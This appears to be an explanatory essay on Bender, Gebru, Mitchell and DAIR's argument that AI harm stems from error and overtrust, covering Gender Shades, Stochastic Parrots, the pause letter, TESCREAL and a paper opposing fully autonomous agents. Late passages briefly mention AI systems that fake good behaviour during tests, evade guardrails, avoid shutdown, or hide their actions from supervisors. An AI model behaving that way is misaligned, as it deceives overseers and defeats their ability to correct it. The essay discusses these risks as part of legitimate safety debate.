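# Bender, Gebru, Mitchell and the DAIR Institute on Where AI Harm Comes From

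## 2018 to 2021: biased systems and the "Stochastic Parrots" paper

Researchers who think artificial intelligence (AI) is dangerous disagree about where the danger comes from. Some think AI systems hurt people because the systems make mistakes or repeat prejudices from their training data, and because companies, police forces and ordinary users trust the output anyway. On this view, a more accurate system should usually be safer. Others think the worst harm comes from a system that works very well but pursues an aim its makers never intended, which specialists call misalignment. They worry that a more capable system may therefore be more dangerous, and some of them think misalignment could end in human extinction.

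Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell are among the best-known advocates of the view that AI harm comes from error and overtrust, which means relying on a system's output more than its accuracy warrants. Bender is a professor of computational linguistics at the University of Washington. Gebru trained as an electrical engineer, moved into computer vision and now leads the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Mitchell co-led Google's Ethical AI team with Gebru and now works at Hugging Face, which hosts a platform for sharing AI models. The three do not agree on everything. Gebru once wrote, "I'm not worried about machines taking over the world," and said that groupthink and arrogance among AI researchers worried her more (quoted in Simonite, 2021, *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*).

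### Gender Shades

Gebru's best-known early evidence came from a test of three commercial programs that label a photographed face male or female. She ran it in the spring of 2017 with Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In two existing collections of test photographs, 79.6% and 86.2% of the people had lighter skin, so for *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) assembled official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries for the number of women in parliament and for skin tones at opposite ends of the range. A dermatologist placed each face on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. *Gender Shades* counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker.

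All three programs failed most often on women with darker skin. The error rates, in percent, were:

| Program | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

The programs were right between 87.9% and 93.7% of the time over the whole set, so a buyer who saw only those averages would not have known about the gap between groups. None of the three companies' documentation gave results on the standard tests of the feature. To check whether poorer photographs from the African parliaments explained the gap, Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison on South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and the members' skin tones varied. Every person Microsoft's program misclassified there was a darker-skinned woman. The cause remained unknown. Skin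 tone itself might have caused the errors, or the training photographs might have included too few faces and hairstyles like these women's.

*Gender Shades* tested programs that guessed a person's sex, not programs that identified the person, though press accounts often describe it as a test of face recognition. Buolamwini and Gebru warn that police could wrongly accuse someone by trusting a confident match from security footage, but they infer this risk from errors in guessing sex. The figures are also out of date. IBM announced in 2020 that it would stop selling general-purpose face analysis software, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire gender labels from its service. The method of breaking an average down by group lasted, and Gebru brought the same suspicion of flattering averages to her work on language.

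### Form without meaning

A language model is a program that predicts text. During training, software shows it a passage with a word missing, and the model assigns a probability to each word that might fill the gap. Bender (2021) illustrates this task in the lecture slides *On the dangers of stochastic parrots* with two fill-in questions, one with a blank at the end of the sentence and one with a masked word in the middle. After each prediction, the software adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the original word slightly more probable next time. It repeats this over a huge amount of text. To write, the model chooses a probable next word, adds it to the passage and predicts again. Google's BERT, from 2019, had 340 million parameters and 16 gigabytes of training text. OpenAI's GPT-3, a year later, had 175 billion parameters and 570 gigabytes.

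Nothing in this procedure connects the word "coconut" to a coconut. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), argue from this gap that such training cannot teach a system meaning. They call the marks or sounds of language its form. They define meaning as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is something a speaker intends to communicate with it. To understand is to recover *i* from *e*. A system that receives only *e* has no data about *i*, and more examples of *e* do not help.

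Their thought experiment has two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and chatting by telegraph. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is good at statistics, and in time it can predict how B will answer almost anything. It then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A sends plans for a coconut catapult, the octopus cannot tell a rope from a coconut, so it sends back the sort of praise B used to give. A is satisfied because she reads meaning into the reply herself. But when a bear chases A and she begs for help making a weapon from some sticks, the octopus cannot help. Bender and Koller gave a similar plea to GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

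Bender and Koller limit the claim to systems trained only to predict text. They grant that photographs paired with words could supply some of what such systems lack. They also note that computer code often comes with unit tests, small checks that pair an input with the correct output, and grant that a learner able to interpret those tests might work out what the code means. Developers have since trained leading models on images and on programming tasks where the code runs, so the argument in its strict form no longer covers those models.

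A second difficulty is that it is unclear what would count against the claim. Bender and Koller predict that a model with access only to form would fail a sensitive enough test. But they also consider programs that learn to translate without ever seeing a translated sentence. They write that if these programs matched ordinary translation software, the result would seem to contradict them, but they then suggest that accurate translation might not need understanding after all. They could explain any success the same way, by saying that the task never required meaning.

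The argument about harm depends on a much weaker claim. People supply the meaning themselves when they read fluent text, whether or not there is any behind it, as A did when she accepted the praise for her catapult.

### The 2021 paper, risk by risk

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) centered *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper for a March 2021 conference on fairness in computing, on that habit of readers. They asked at what size a language model becomes too big. The paper lists four names, one of them "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Bender's slides list seven authors, including Mitchell.

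Bender and colleagues begin with energy use. They compare the average person's carbon dioxide emissions, about 5 tonnes a year, with a 2019 estimate by Emma Strubell's group that training one translation model emitted 284 tonnes. The training used neural architecture search, in which software tries many designs to find the best. Strubell's group also estimated that a gain of 0.1 on BLEU, the usual score for translation quality, cost about $150,000 in computing. Bender and colleagues ask who benefits from such models and who bears the environmental harm. They note that rising seas threaten the Maldives and that floods had just hit 800,000 people in Sudan, yet nobody was building comparable models for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

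The 284-tonne estimate was about 88 times too high. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) put the figure at 3.2 tonnes. Most of the team worked at Google and had access to the details of the actual run. Strubell's group had assumed that the search trained full-sized models, but Google's researchers had searched with a small stand-in task and scaled up only the winning designs. They had also used more efficient chips and data centers than the estimate assumed. A search of this kind also serves many later models, so it makes little sense to count its full emissions against each one.

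This correction removes the paper's most striking number, but it doesn't settle the matter in Google's favor. Patterson and colleagues estimate that an ordinary training run for GPT-3 emitted 552 tonnes, nearly twice the mistaken figure. At 5 tonnes per person, that equals the yearly emissions of about 110 people, or about three round trips of a passenger jet between San Francisco and New York. The run used roughly 0.01% as much electricity as Google did in 2019. The concern about rising emissions was therefore justified, but a single training run in 2020 was small compared with the rest of the industry. Both groups point out that answering users' queries can consume more energy than training.

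The next risk is that even a very large sample of the web can underrepresent some groups, and Bender and colleagues trace the stages at which this happens. Younger people and people in rich countries are online more, and harassment drives others off the big sites. OpenAI collected GPT-2's training text by following links that Reddit users had posted. In a 2016 survey, 67% of Reddit's US users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Women and girls made up 8.8% to 15% of contributors to Wikipedia, another common source. For GPT-3, OpenAI filtered a crawl of the web by keeping pages that resembled GPT-2's collection, so Reddit users' choices shaped that data too. Another widely used collection leaves out every page containing a word from a list of about 400, most of them related to sex. This removes pornography, but it also removes some pages from sites that LGBTQ people built for themselves,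 where listed words such as "twink" are in ordinary use.

The Reddit percentages are weaker evidence than they look because they describe the people who picked the links, not the people who wrote the linked pages. "Stochastic Parrots" doesn't measure how much the choice of links skews the text. The studies it cites of the models' behavior are stronger evidence. One found that BERT associated phrases about disabled people with more negative words. Another got models like GPT-3 to produce toxic sentences from harmless prompts. Bender and colleagues add that a model keeps the language of its training date while social movements keep changing how people talk, a problem they call "value-lock".

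Developers can find such problems by inspecting the data only if somebody knows what is in it. Training sets grew from 16 gigabytes for BERT to 745 gigabytes for Google's Switch-C in 2021, and Bender and colleagues warn of "documentation debt", where a dataset lacks proper documentation and has become too big to document afterwards. They argue that testing the finished model is no full substitute, because testers have to know in advance which groups to check for, and because the software that scores toxicity tends to rate sentences as more toxic simply for naming a marginalized group. They propose setting a budget for documentation and collecting no more text than it covers. This rule would probably have prevented GPT-3 if applied strictly.

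"Stochastic Parrots" also argues that large language models take research time away from other work. About 26% of the papers it sampled from three leading language-technology conferences since 2018 cited BERT. Much of that research aimed to beat tests of language understanding, but some of the high scores did not reflect understanding. Bender and Koller had reported that BERT's score on one test of reasoning about arguments fell to chance once researchers removed telltale word patterns from the questions. Researchers might instead have spent the time building smaller, better-documented datasets in more languages.

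### Fluent text and an arrest

These problems matter more because readers mostly don't treat a model's output as the product of a statistical procedure. People automatically interpret words by imagining what the writer believes and wants, even when there was no writer. "Stochastic Parrots" describes a language model as "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how they tend to combine, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". "Stochastic" means governed by probability. Bender and colleagues expect harm because people read meaning into text that was produced without it. No person wrote or meant synthetic text, and no one is accountable for its truth, but it can still pass on stereotypes, or fill an extremist message board with imaginary supporters so that recruits feel they have company.

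The most concrete case in "Stochastic Parrots" is older than the models the paper discusses. In 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation software turned his Arabic post, "good morning," into "hurt them" in English and "attack them" in Hebrew. Both translations were fluent, so nothing in the wording suggested an error to readers who didn't know Arabic.

The software had no goal that conflicted with anyone's. Its makers wanted translations, it produced a bad one, and police acted on it. A better translation would have prevented the harm, and so would an officer who checked with an Arabic speaker. "Stochastic Parrots" warns that fluency can improve faster than accuracy, in which case each new system gives readers fewer signs of error and more reason to trust it. Bender and her colleagues expected large models to make this worse by producing long, coherent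 passages. That was a forecast, and one mistranslated phrase is weak evidence for it. The case shows that software can contribute to harm without having a goal of its own, but it is not evidence against the risk of misalignment.

Bender and colleagues ask researchers to weigh the energy and money a project will take before starting it, and to choose training text deliberately rather than take whatever is easy to scrape. They recommend consulting early with people whom the product might hurt and running "pre-mortems", exercises in which a team imagines that its product has failed and works back to the causes. They acknowledge that larger models had improved speech recognition, which helps deaf people through automatic captions, and they suggest watermarks and regulation as possible ways to keep such uses while limiting synthetic text. They are stricter about imitating people, and call work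 on synthetic human behavior "a bright line in ethical AI development", where developers need to understand the consequences beforehand.

### The dispute with Google

Google had objected to the paper months before it appeared. Jeff Dean, the company's head of AI research, set out the objections in an email to staff, which Platformer reproduced in full in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. He wrote that reviewers had received the draft one day before its deadline, when the rules required two weeks, and that it ignored newer research on making models more efficient and less biased. According to the notes Simonite describes, a further internal document, which Gebru's manager could read aloud to her but not hand over, contained the complaint that the paper was too bleak.

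MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) reported that the draft had 128 references and did mention work on smaller models and on measuring bias, though its authors thought this work had not gone far enough. Gebru told the magazine that she and her co-authors had sought comments from people who build large models and from people likely to disagree. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review.

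Dean had a point about efficiency, and the 284-tonne figure, which he helped correct as a coauthor, became its best illustration. But the details needed for the correction were inside Google. Gebru says she repeatedly asked what exactly was wrong and how she might fix it, and that the only reply was an order to withdraw the paper or take the Google names off it. The authors later partly conceded the point about bias, too. By September 2021 Bender was citing a new study as partial proof that further training on carefully chosen text can change what a model produces.

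Gebru offered to remove her name if Google told her who had reviewed the paper and how, and wrote that she would otherwise leave at a later date. In December 2020 Google ended her employment immediately. Dean said the company had accepted her resignation; Gebru says it fired her. Mitchell then used a script to search her work email for notes on alleged discrimination, Simonite reports, and Google fired her on February 19, 2021. Google accused her of taking confidential documents and other employees' private data, according to Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021). Mitchell wrote that Gebru's firing had traumatized the team and that Google was punishing them for it, according to Bloomberg News' *Google fires researcher Meg Mitchell, escalating AI saga* (2021). On December 2, 2021, Gebru founded DAIR to do research outside the influence of the big technology companies, as she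 announced in DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021).

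## 2022 to 2024: the reply to the pause letter and the critique of extinction warnings

Sixteen months after Gebru founded DAIR, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) cited "Stochastic Parrots" in support of fears very different from DAIR's. Its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated March 22, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, FLI wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts were to write rules that would make such systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue, as could the use of products already on the market, according to FLI's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023).

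The letter combined ordinary worries about propaganda and lost jobs with a warning about "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Its first sentence attributed "profound risks" to "AI systems with human-competitive intelligence", and a footnote listed twelve works in support, beginning with "Stochastic Parrots". "They basically say the opposite of what we say and cite our paper?" Gebru said, according to Computing's *'AI doom' letter sparks a backlash*.

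FLI's president, Max Tegmark, replied in the Reuters article *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that a citation "just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence". The citation was wrong even by that standard, because Bender and her colleagues had described serious risks from language models but denied that the models understood language at all.

### The statement of March 31, 2023

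Bender, Gebru and Mitchell answered the pause letter with Angelina McMillan-Major, a linguist and the other listed author of *Stochastic Parrots*. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* says that the harms of "so-called AI" are already here and "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems".

They agreed with several of FLI's recommendations, such as watermarking to help people tell synthetic media from real, and pointed out that they had made them first, in 2021. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals, as Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reported. AI hype is their term for claims that exaggerate what AI systems are or can do, and they applied it to FLI's phrase "powerful digital minds". In a passage quoted by Axbom (2023), they argued that such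 language leads people to imagine a sentient being behind the text, so they trust ChatGPT's output too readily and hold the program responsible instead of the company that built it. On this view, warnings about superhuman AI encourage overtrust much as advertisements do.

PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reproduces the harms they wanted people to discuss instead:

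- Companies exploit workers and commit "massive data theft" to build products that enrich a few firms.
- Synthetic media reproduces oppression and damages the supply of reliable information.
- Power collects in few hands, which makes inequality worse.

Gebru later illustrated the first with the example of Kenyan workers who had filtered ChatGPT's output. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, she recalled a newspaper report in which one worker said five months of this work had damaged his mental state so badly that he lost his family.

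According to *Ethicists fire back at 'AI Pause' letter* (Coldewey, 2023), the four authors wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs, label synthetic media, and answer for their products' output. Mitchell had a practical reason to care about the data. She told the US Senate she had found that collecting more of it tended to repeat the same skews instead of giving a fuller picture (Mitchell, 2024). The four also objected to FLI's hope that a pause would let society "adapt". They saw the race to build larger models as a series of business decisions that regulation could change.

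Mitchell also told Reuters that nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT-4", so it was unclear which systems the pause would cover. She thought the letter took questionable ideas for granted and promoted priorities that suited FLI's supporters. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," she said.

The two sides' practical demands overlapped more than their tone suggests. FLI had also asked for audits, new regulators and legal liability for harm that AI causes. They disagreed mainly over training. A company could have obeyed every rule in the March 31 statement and kept building larger models. FLI's pause, for its part, would not have addressed the data that OpenAI had already taken.

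Two months later, more than 350 people signed a one-sentence warning that called the "risk of extinction from AI" a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as Goudarzi (2023) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind these systems. The critics make several separate arguments against such warnings, and some are much better than others.

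### Thin evidence

Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* reported that Bender agreed AI labs were in an out-of-control race, but wrote that no one had developed a "digital mind" or was developing one. FLI's footnote gives this objection some support. About two-thirds of the twelve works it cites deal with misalignment or the control of advanced AI, and these are mostly books and theoretical papers. None reports an accident in which a misaligned system did large-scale harm.

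Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, whose work FLI also cited, told Reuters that it was sensible to consider unlikely events with devastating consequences. This is a fair reply, since demanding a past example would rule out every warning about extinction. But it gives no estimate of how unlikely the event is, and a policy as disruptive as a moratorium needs one.

Bender's objection also rules out less than it seems to, because a system could be misaligned without being conscious or understanding words as people do. FLI invited confusion on this point by writing about "minds", but showing that GPT-4 had no mind would not show that its successors could never pursue a harmful aim. The charge that the evidence was thin was a judgment about what researchers had in 2023, and new evidence could overturn it.

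It also doesn't apply to every extinction warning. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue that existing systems could make known threats worse, for instance by influencing decisions on climate change or nuclear war. FLI cited this paper too, and Shiri Dori-Hacohen also objected. "AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks," she told Reuters. Her position is awkward for both camps because she argues that ordinary, flawed AI could contribute to human extinction without any goal of its own.

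### Does the talk of extinction distract people?

Another complaint is that warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from present harms, and Gebru gives a personal example. She said in the Truthdig discussion that when CNN asked Hinton about the concerns that had led to her losing her job at Google, he called them minuscule compared with his own. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made a related criticism of the pause letter. According to Fortune's *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (2023), they thought it dwelt on speculative threats and proposed nothing against careless use, unpaid use of artists' work or leaks of personal data. That goes too far, since the letter asked for liability and watermarks.

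FLI answered that it acknowledged discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power as real harms of AI. In October 2023 it joined the group Encode Justice in a letter proposing three US policies against both current and future harms. *Nature* had urged people in an editorial to stop talking about a future AI doomsday. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk asks in reply why we shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. Caring about both is logically possible, but whether people manage to do so is a question for experiments.

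Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, of the University of Zurich, ran those experiments and published them in PNAS in 2025 as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The three online survey experiments had 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Hoes and Gilardi registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick a convenient result afterwards. Some participants read news headlines presenting AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read headlines about its immediate effects on society or about its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then measured how much each kind of risk worried participants.

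The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about current harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats this result as evidence against a simple distraction effect in individuals, since fear of one AI danger does not seem to reduce fear of another. Participants were also much more concerned about immediate risks than about existential ones. Reading a few headlines is a poor substitute for years of news coverage, but a sample this large should have revealed a sizable immediate effect.

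The experiments could not measure where money goes or how lawmakers spend their time. Attention is limited in both cases, because a grant or a committee hearing devoted to one subject is unavailable for another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* leaves this question open, but cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), including Mitchell and Dori-Hacohen, make a similar argument about research. They argue that the emphasis on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system able to do most of what human minds can, makes it harder for researchers to justify what they choose to work on.

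Gebru's version was about money from the start. In a 2022 essay for Wired, she argued that wealthy backers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, were steering AI research in a harmful direction in the name of safety. By 2023 she was citing Anthropic, which had raised hundreds of millions of dollars from such backers, much of it from the cryptocurrency founder Sam Bankman-Fried. The Zurich result does not apply to this argument. Establishing it would require evidence that the money would otherwise have funded work on present harms, but much of it might have gone to ordinary technology investments.

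A legislative example has a similar weakness. Tech Policy Press' *Weaponizing AGI* describes a bill, passed by the US House in May 2025, that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years and endangered most of workers' existing protections against it. The Senate later removed the ban. Republican lawmakers' comments suggested they wanted to favor innovation over strict rules. Promises about future AI may well have helped their case, but warnings that AI could kill everyone are a poor argument for leaving it unregulated.

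*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) goes through the distraction argument premise by premise and finds simpler explanations for much of the evidence. For example, the release of ChatGPT could have caused both the rush of investment and the rise in alarm. The paper accepts that extinction talk could distract if people spoke only about abstract future systems and explicitly played down current harms. Hinton's remark, as Gebru reports it, comes close to that.

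Gebru also signed an open letter, published in Free Press' *Digital-Justice and Human-Rights Experts from Across the Globe Raise Concerns*, against letting technology executives define the risks of AI. Its signers write that for refugees who lose the right to asylum, "the present risks are existential". Here "existential" refers to the ruin of one person's life rather than the end of humanity. That difference is a good reason to ask who sets priorities, but it doesn't help anyone compare the two dangers.

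### Who gains, and who is responsible

Elon Musk is the critics' best example of a man who profits from alarm. His foundation was a major donor to FLI, and he signed the pause letter. Gebru sees a pattern in his behavior. After Google bought DeepMind, he warned of catastrophe and helped found OpenAI. After Microsoft's money made OpenAI powerful, he called for a pause and then announced another AI company. Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist who works with Gebru, told Popular Science that the people who now fear AGI first promoted it as humanity's savior and persuaded billionaires to fund it. Executives can also make a product seem powerful by describing it as frightening.

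Tegmark told Reuters that Musk had no part in drafting the letter and that the campaign was "not about one company". The argument also fits some signers much better than others. Altman had a company to promote, but Hinton had left Google only weeks before he signed the extinction statement, and most academics who signed had no comparable stake. Opponents of a pause had interests too. Fortune quotes the head of a data company that had just connected its products to ChatGPT, who thought the concerns were valid but said it was hard "to put the genie back in the bottle". Readers have good reason to check an executive's claims more carefully when the executive profits from them, but not to dismiss those claims without checking.

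The argument about responsibility is stronger. If people describe a chatbot as a mind with plans, a company can more easily present its own decision to release the chatbot as something the chatbot did. The March 31 statement says, "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders." *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* likewise warns that organizations that describe a system in human-like terms may overstate its independence and obscure the human decisions behind it.

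However, this is an argument about who should answer for harm, while misalignment is a claim about how harm happens, and both can be true of the same event. If a company's system turns out to be misaligned, the company still chose to train and release it, and FLI itself wanted developers to be liable. The disagreement matters most for when to act. Liability and disclosure work well when a court can compensate the victims and the company can fix its product. They are little use after a catastrophe that leaves no court, so people who expect such a catastrophe want to restrict training in advance.

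### The TESCREAL paper

Gebru and Torres went further and asked why anyone wanted to build AGI in the first place. They answered in a 2024 paper for the journal *First Monday*. TESCREAL is their acronym for seven overlapping movements:

| Movement | Central idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Use technology to enhance human beings radically |
| Extropianism | The first organized transhumanist movement, from around 1990 |
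| Singularitarianism | A machine that improves itself will soon far surpass us |
| Cosmism | Spread through space and re-engineer the universe |
| Rationalism | Train people to reason better |
| Effective altruism | Use evidence to do as much good as possible |
| Longtermism | Give great weight to effects on the distant future |

They argue that transhumanism historically links the group to eugenics. Early eugenicists tried to change populations by controlling who had children, and some of them developed the idea of surpassing humanity. Genetic engineering and other new technologies later offered a way to try this within a single generation. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarizes the evidence as shared ancestry, overlapping membership, a common belief in coming paradise or doom, and discriminatory attitudes, including a fixation on IQ. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* concludes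 that the movement to build AGI harms marginalized groups while using talk of "safety" to evade accountability.

Torres explained the longtermist arithmetic at the Truthdig event. By one estimate, 10<sup>58</sup> people could live in the accessible universe. Cutting the risk of extinction by one part in 10<sup>40</sup> would then save 10<sup>18</sup> lives on average, over a hundred million times the number of people alive today. Anyone who accepts this calculation can justify neglecting almost any present harm. Gebru added that this reasoning suits billionaires, because by its logic they should save humanity instead of giving away their money or treating their workers better.

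In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Ozy Brennan, a writer sympathetic to effective altruism, grants that the acronym identifies something real, since AI's loudest enthusiasts and its most frightened critics share assumptions that outsiders would find strange, such as that human minds are not unique and that intelligence should spread to the stars. But Brennan thinks Torres wrongly treats people who share these assumptions as followers of a single creed. The investor Marc Andreessen says that people who delay AI have blood on their hands, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the rationalist community, wants AI research stopped indefinitely. A label that covers both men is little help in predicting what either will do. Many effective altruists also worry about AI without accepting transhumanism.

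Brennan replies that hardly anyone relies on the arithmetic. People who fear AI generally expect it soon and think disaster reasonably likely, so the lives of people already born are reason enough to act. If so, their dispute with Torres is mostly about facts. This seems true of many of them, though Gebru recalls hearing the tiny-probability argument from someone who had attended an effective altruism conference more than ten years earlier.

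Gebru supplies some of the best evidence against explaining the fear by ideology. She said that neither Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, had belonged to the bundle, and she suspected that a conversation with Tegmark had changed Bengio's mind. Perhaps it did, but that wouldn't show that the argument that persuaded him was a bad one. The pause letter's signers were also a mixed group. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, interviewed early signers for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to an article in Communications of the ACM on such interviews, some had signed mainly to get regulators to act faster, and many thought the public wrongly saw AI as either an existential threat or a miracle.

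An idea's origins can't show whether it is true, but they can matter when people believe it mainly because their friends do, since it then helps to know why the friends believe it. The case for worrying about misalignment doesn't have to depend on that kind of trust, because researchers can test how AI systems behave.

### Systems that nobody can fully test

The most useful argument in the TESCREAL paper is about safety testing, and it doesn't depend on this history. To test whether a product is safe, engineers must know what it is for. They list the tasks and conditions it must handle, try it under those conditions, and tell buyers not to use it for anything else. Buolamwini and Gebru could measure the failures of face-labeling programs because each program had one job and a known right answer. A system that is supposed to do anything has no such list of tasks and conditions, so Gebru and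 Torres conclude that nobody can design adequate tests for it. They urge researchers to build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead.

One possible reply is to test each use separately. A hospital that wants a general model to summarize patients' records can check it on records, whatever else the model can do. This is sensible, but it moves much of the burden from the company that built the model, where the March 31 statement placed it, to the hospital. It also leaves untested any use that nobody has thought to check.

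Some researchers on the other side of the dispute also distrust testing, for a different reason. Cohen, Kolt, Bengio and others argue in *Science* that governments should prepare for AI systems that nobody can safely test. They worry that an advanced system that plans far ahead might recognize a test and behave well until it was over, and that a test realistic enough to fool the system could give it the chance to do real damage. Gebru and Torres's objection rests on the endless list of possible uses, and would apply even to a system that could not deceive its testers. If they are right, no general-purpose system could be shown to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", so six months would never have been enough for FLI's purpose.

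## 2025 to mid-2026: errors in use, autonomous agents and the parrot phrase revisited

In 2025 Bender and Alex Hanna, a sociologist who had left Google for DAIR, published *The AI Con*, a case against AI hype for a general audience. They argue that people who promise an AI utopia and people who warn of AI doom both believe companies are about to build a thinking machine powerful enough to remake the world. The two groups then argue over what the machine will do, and hardly anyone asks whether today's products work or who pays for them. Gebru was still discussing this idea in November 2026 on a podcast episode, *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, which Duran (2026) introduces by asking whether the apocalyptic story is a marketing scheme to seize natural resources and consolidate power.

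However, two groups can share a belief because it is true. The argument works only if the products do much less than both groups think, and not every reader of the book was persuaded. Bender's own list of press coverage, *Media*, includes a New Scientist review headlined "This new book is a one-sided attempt to puncture the AI bubble".

Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia article from January, that the term does not refer to a coherent set of technologies. John McCarthy and three colleagues coined it to unify a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project. Companies and researchers now apply it to programs that predict protein shapes, play Go, match photographs of faces or write text. Bender says these are separate systems built for different purposes, and that a single name makes them look like one machine that can learn anything.

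In her account, chatbots are the main reason people get the impression that AI has a mind. She cites ELIZA, a 1966 program that mostly turned a user's statements into questions. Its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, was shocked when his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could use it in private. Sellers can give the same impression of products that have nothing to do with conversation by calling them AI too.

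The point about separate systems is right for a protein program, but it applies poorly to the leading language models, since a single model now translates, writes software and works on mathematics. It is also hard to reconcile with Gebru and Torres's complaint that companies build systems too general to test, unless "general" describes how companies sell a product rather than what it can do.

### How much control to give an agent

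Mitchell had meanwhile turned to agents, systems built on a language model that carry out many steps with little human approval. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, sort such systems by how much of a program's course the model determines:

| Level | What the model determines | Who is in control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing; the program just displays its output | Person |
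| Router | Which branch the program takes | Person decides how each function works, system decides when |
| Tool call | Which tool to run and with what inputs | Person decides what gets done, system decides how |
| Multi-step agent | Whether to continue and what to do next | Person decides which functions exist, system decides the rest |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | System |

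They then examine how the benefits and risks for fourteen values, including accuracy, privacy and safety, change from level to level. When a simple processor makes an error, it puts a wrong sentence on a screen. In a system that calls tools, the same error can select the wrong tool, and in a multi-step agent each mistake leads to more. Up to the fourth level, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code can cause a security breach that nobody foresaw. All of these risks are worse when a system is right most of the time, because people are then more likely to trust it when it is wrong.

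Mitchell and colleagues conclude that developers should stop short of full autonomy, in which they find "no clear benefit". That seems too strong, since they also say that an agent becomes more helpful with each level of autonomy. It is also unclear which agents count as fully autonomous. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints", but programmers now routinely let agents write and run code, usually with some limits on what the code can access. If any new code counts, companies are already selling what Mitchell and colleagues oppose, but if only unconstrained code counts, they oppose much less than the paper's title suggests.

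Their closing example is a false alarm from the Cold War. In 1980, they write, computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews ran to their stations and command posts prepared for war. People then compared several warning systems and found that the attack was not real. (The news story they cite concerns a similar alarm in 1979.) In this example, a computer error with no intent behind it might have led to war if nobody had been in a position to check.

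Other parts of the paper share the concerns of people who fear misalignment. Mitchell and colleagues warn that actions that look safe individually could combine to cause harm. They compare this to the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment about a machine that is told to make paperclips and uses up everything else to do so. They also mention instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals give a system the same reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. They worry that an agent might devise a way around its guardrails, and that full autonomy would compound the harms of misalignment. They ask for reliable override systems and ways to verify that agents cannot escape their constraints, both of which are central aims of research on misalignment.

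They differ over where the danger starts. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that software has beliefs or desires, and think the risk comes from people's decision to cede control. Their remedy is to keep a person who can say "no". This works well against a malfunction, as in the missile case, where the officers could compare independent instruments that were incapable of deliberately misleading them. A person supervising an agent that hides what it is doing would need much better evidence than the agent's own account.

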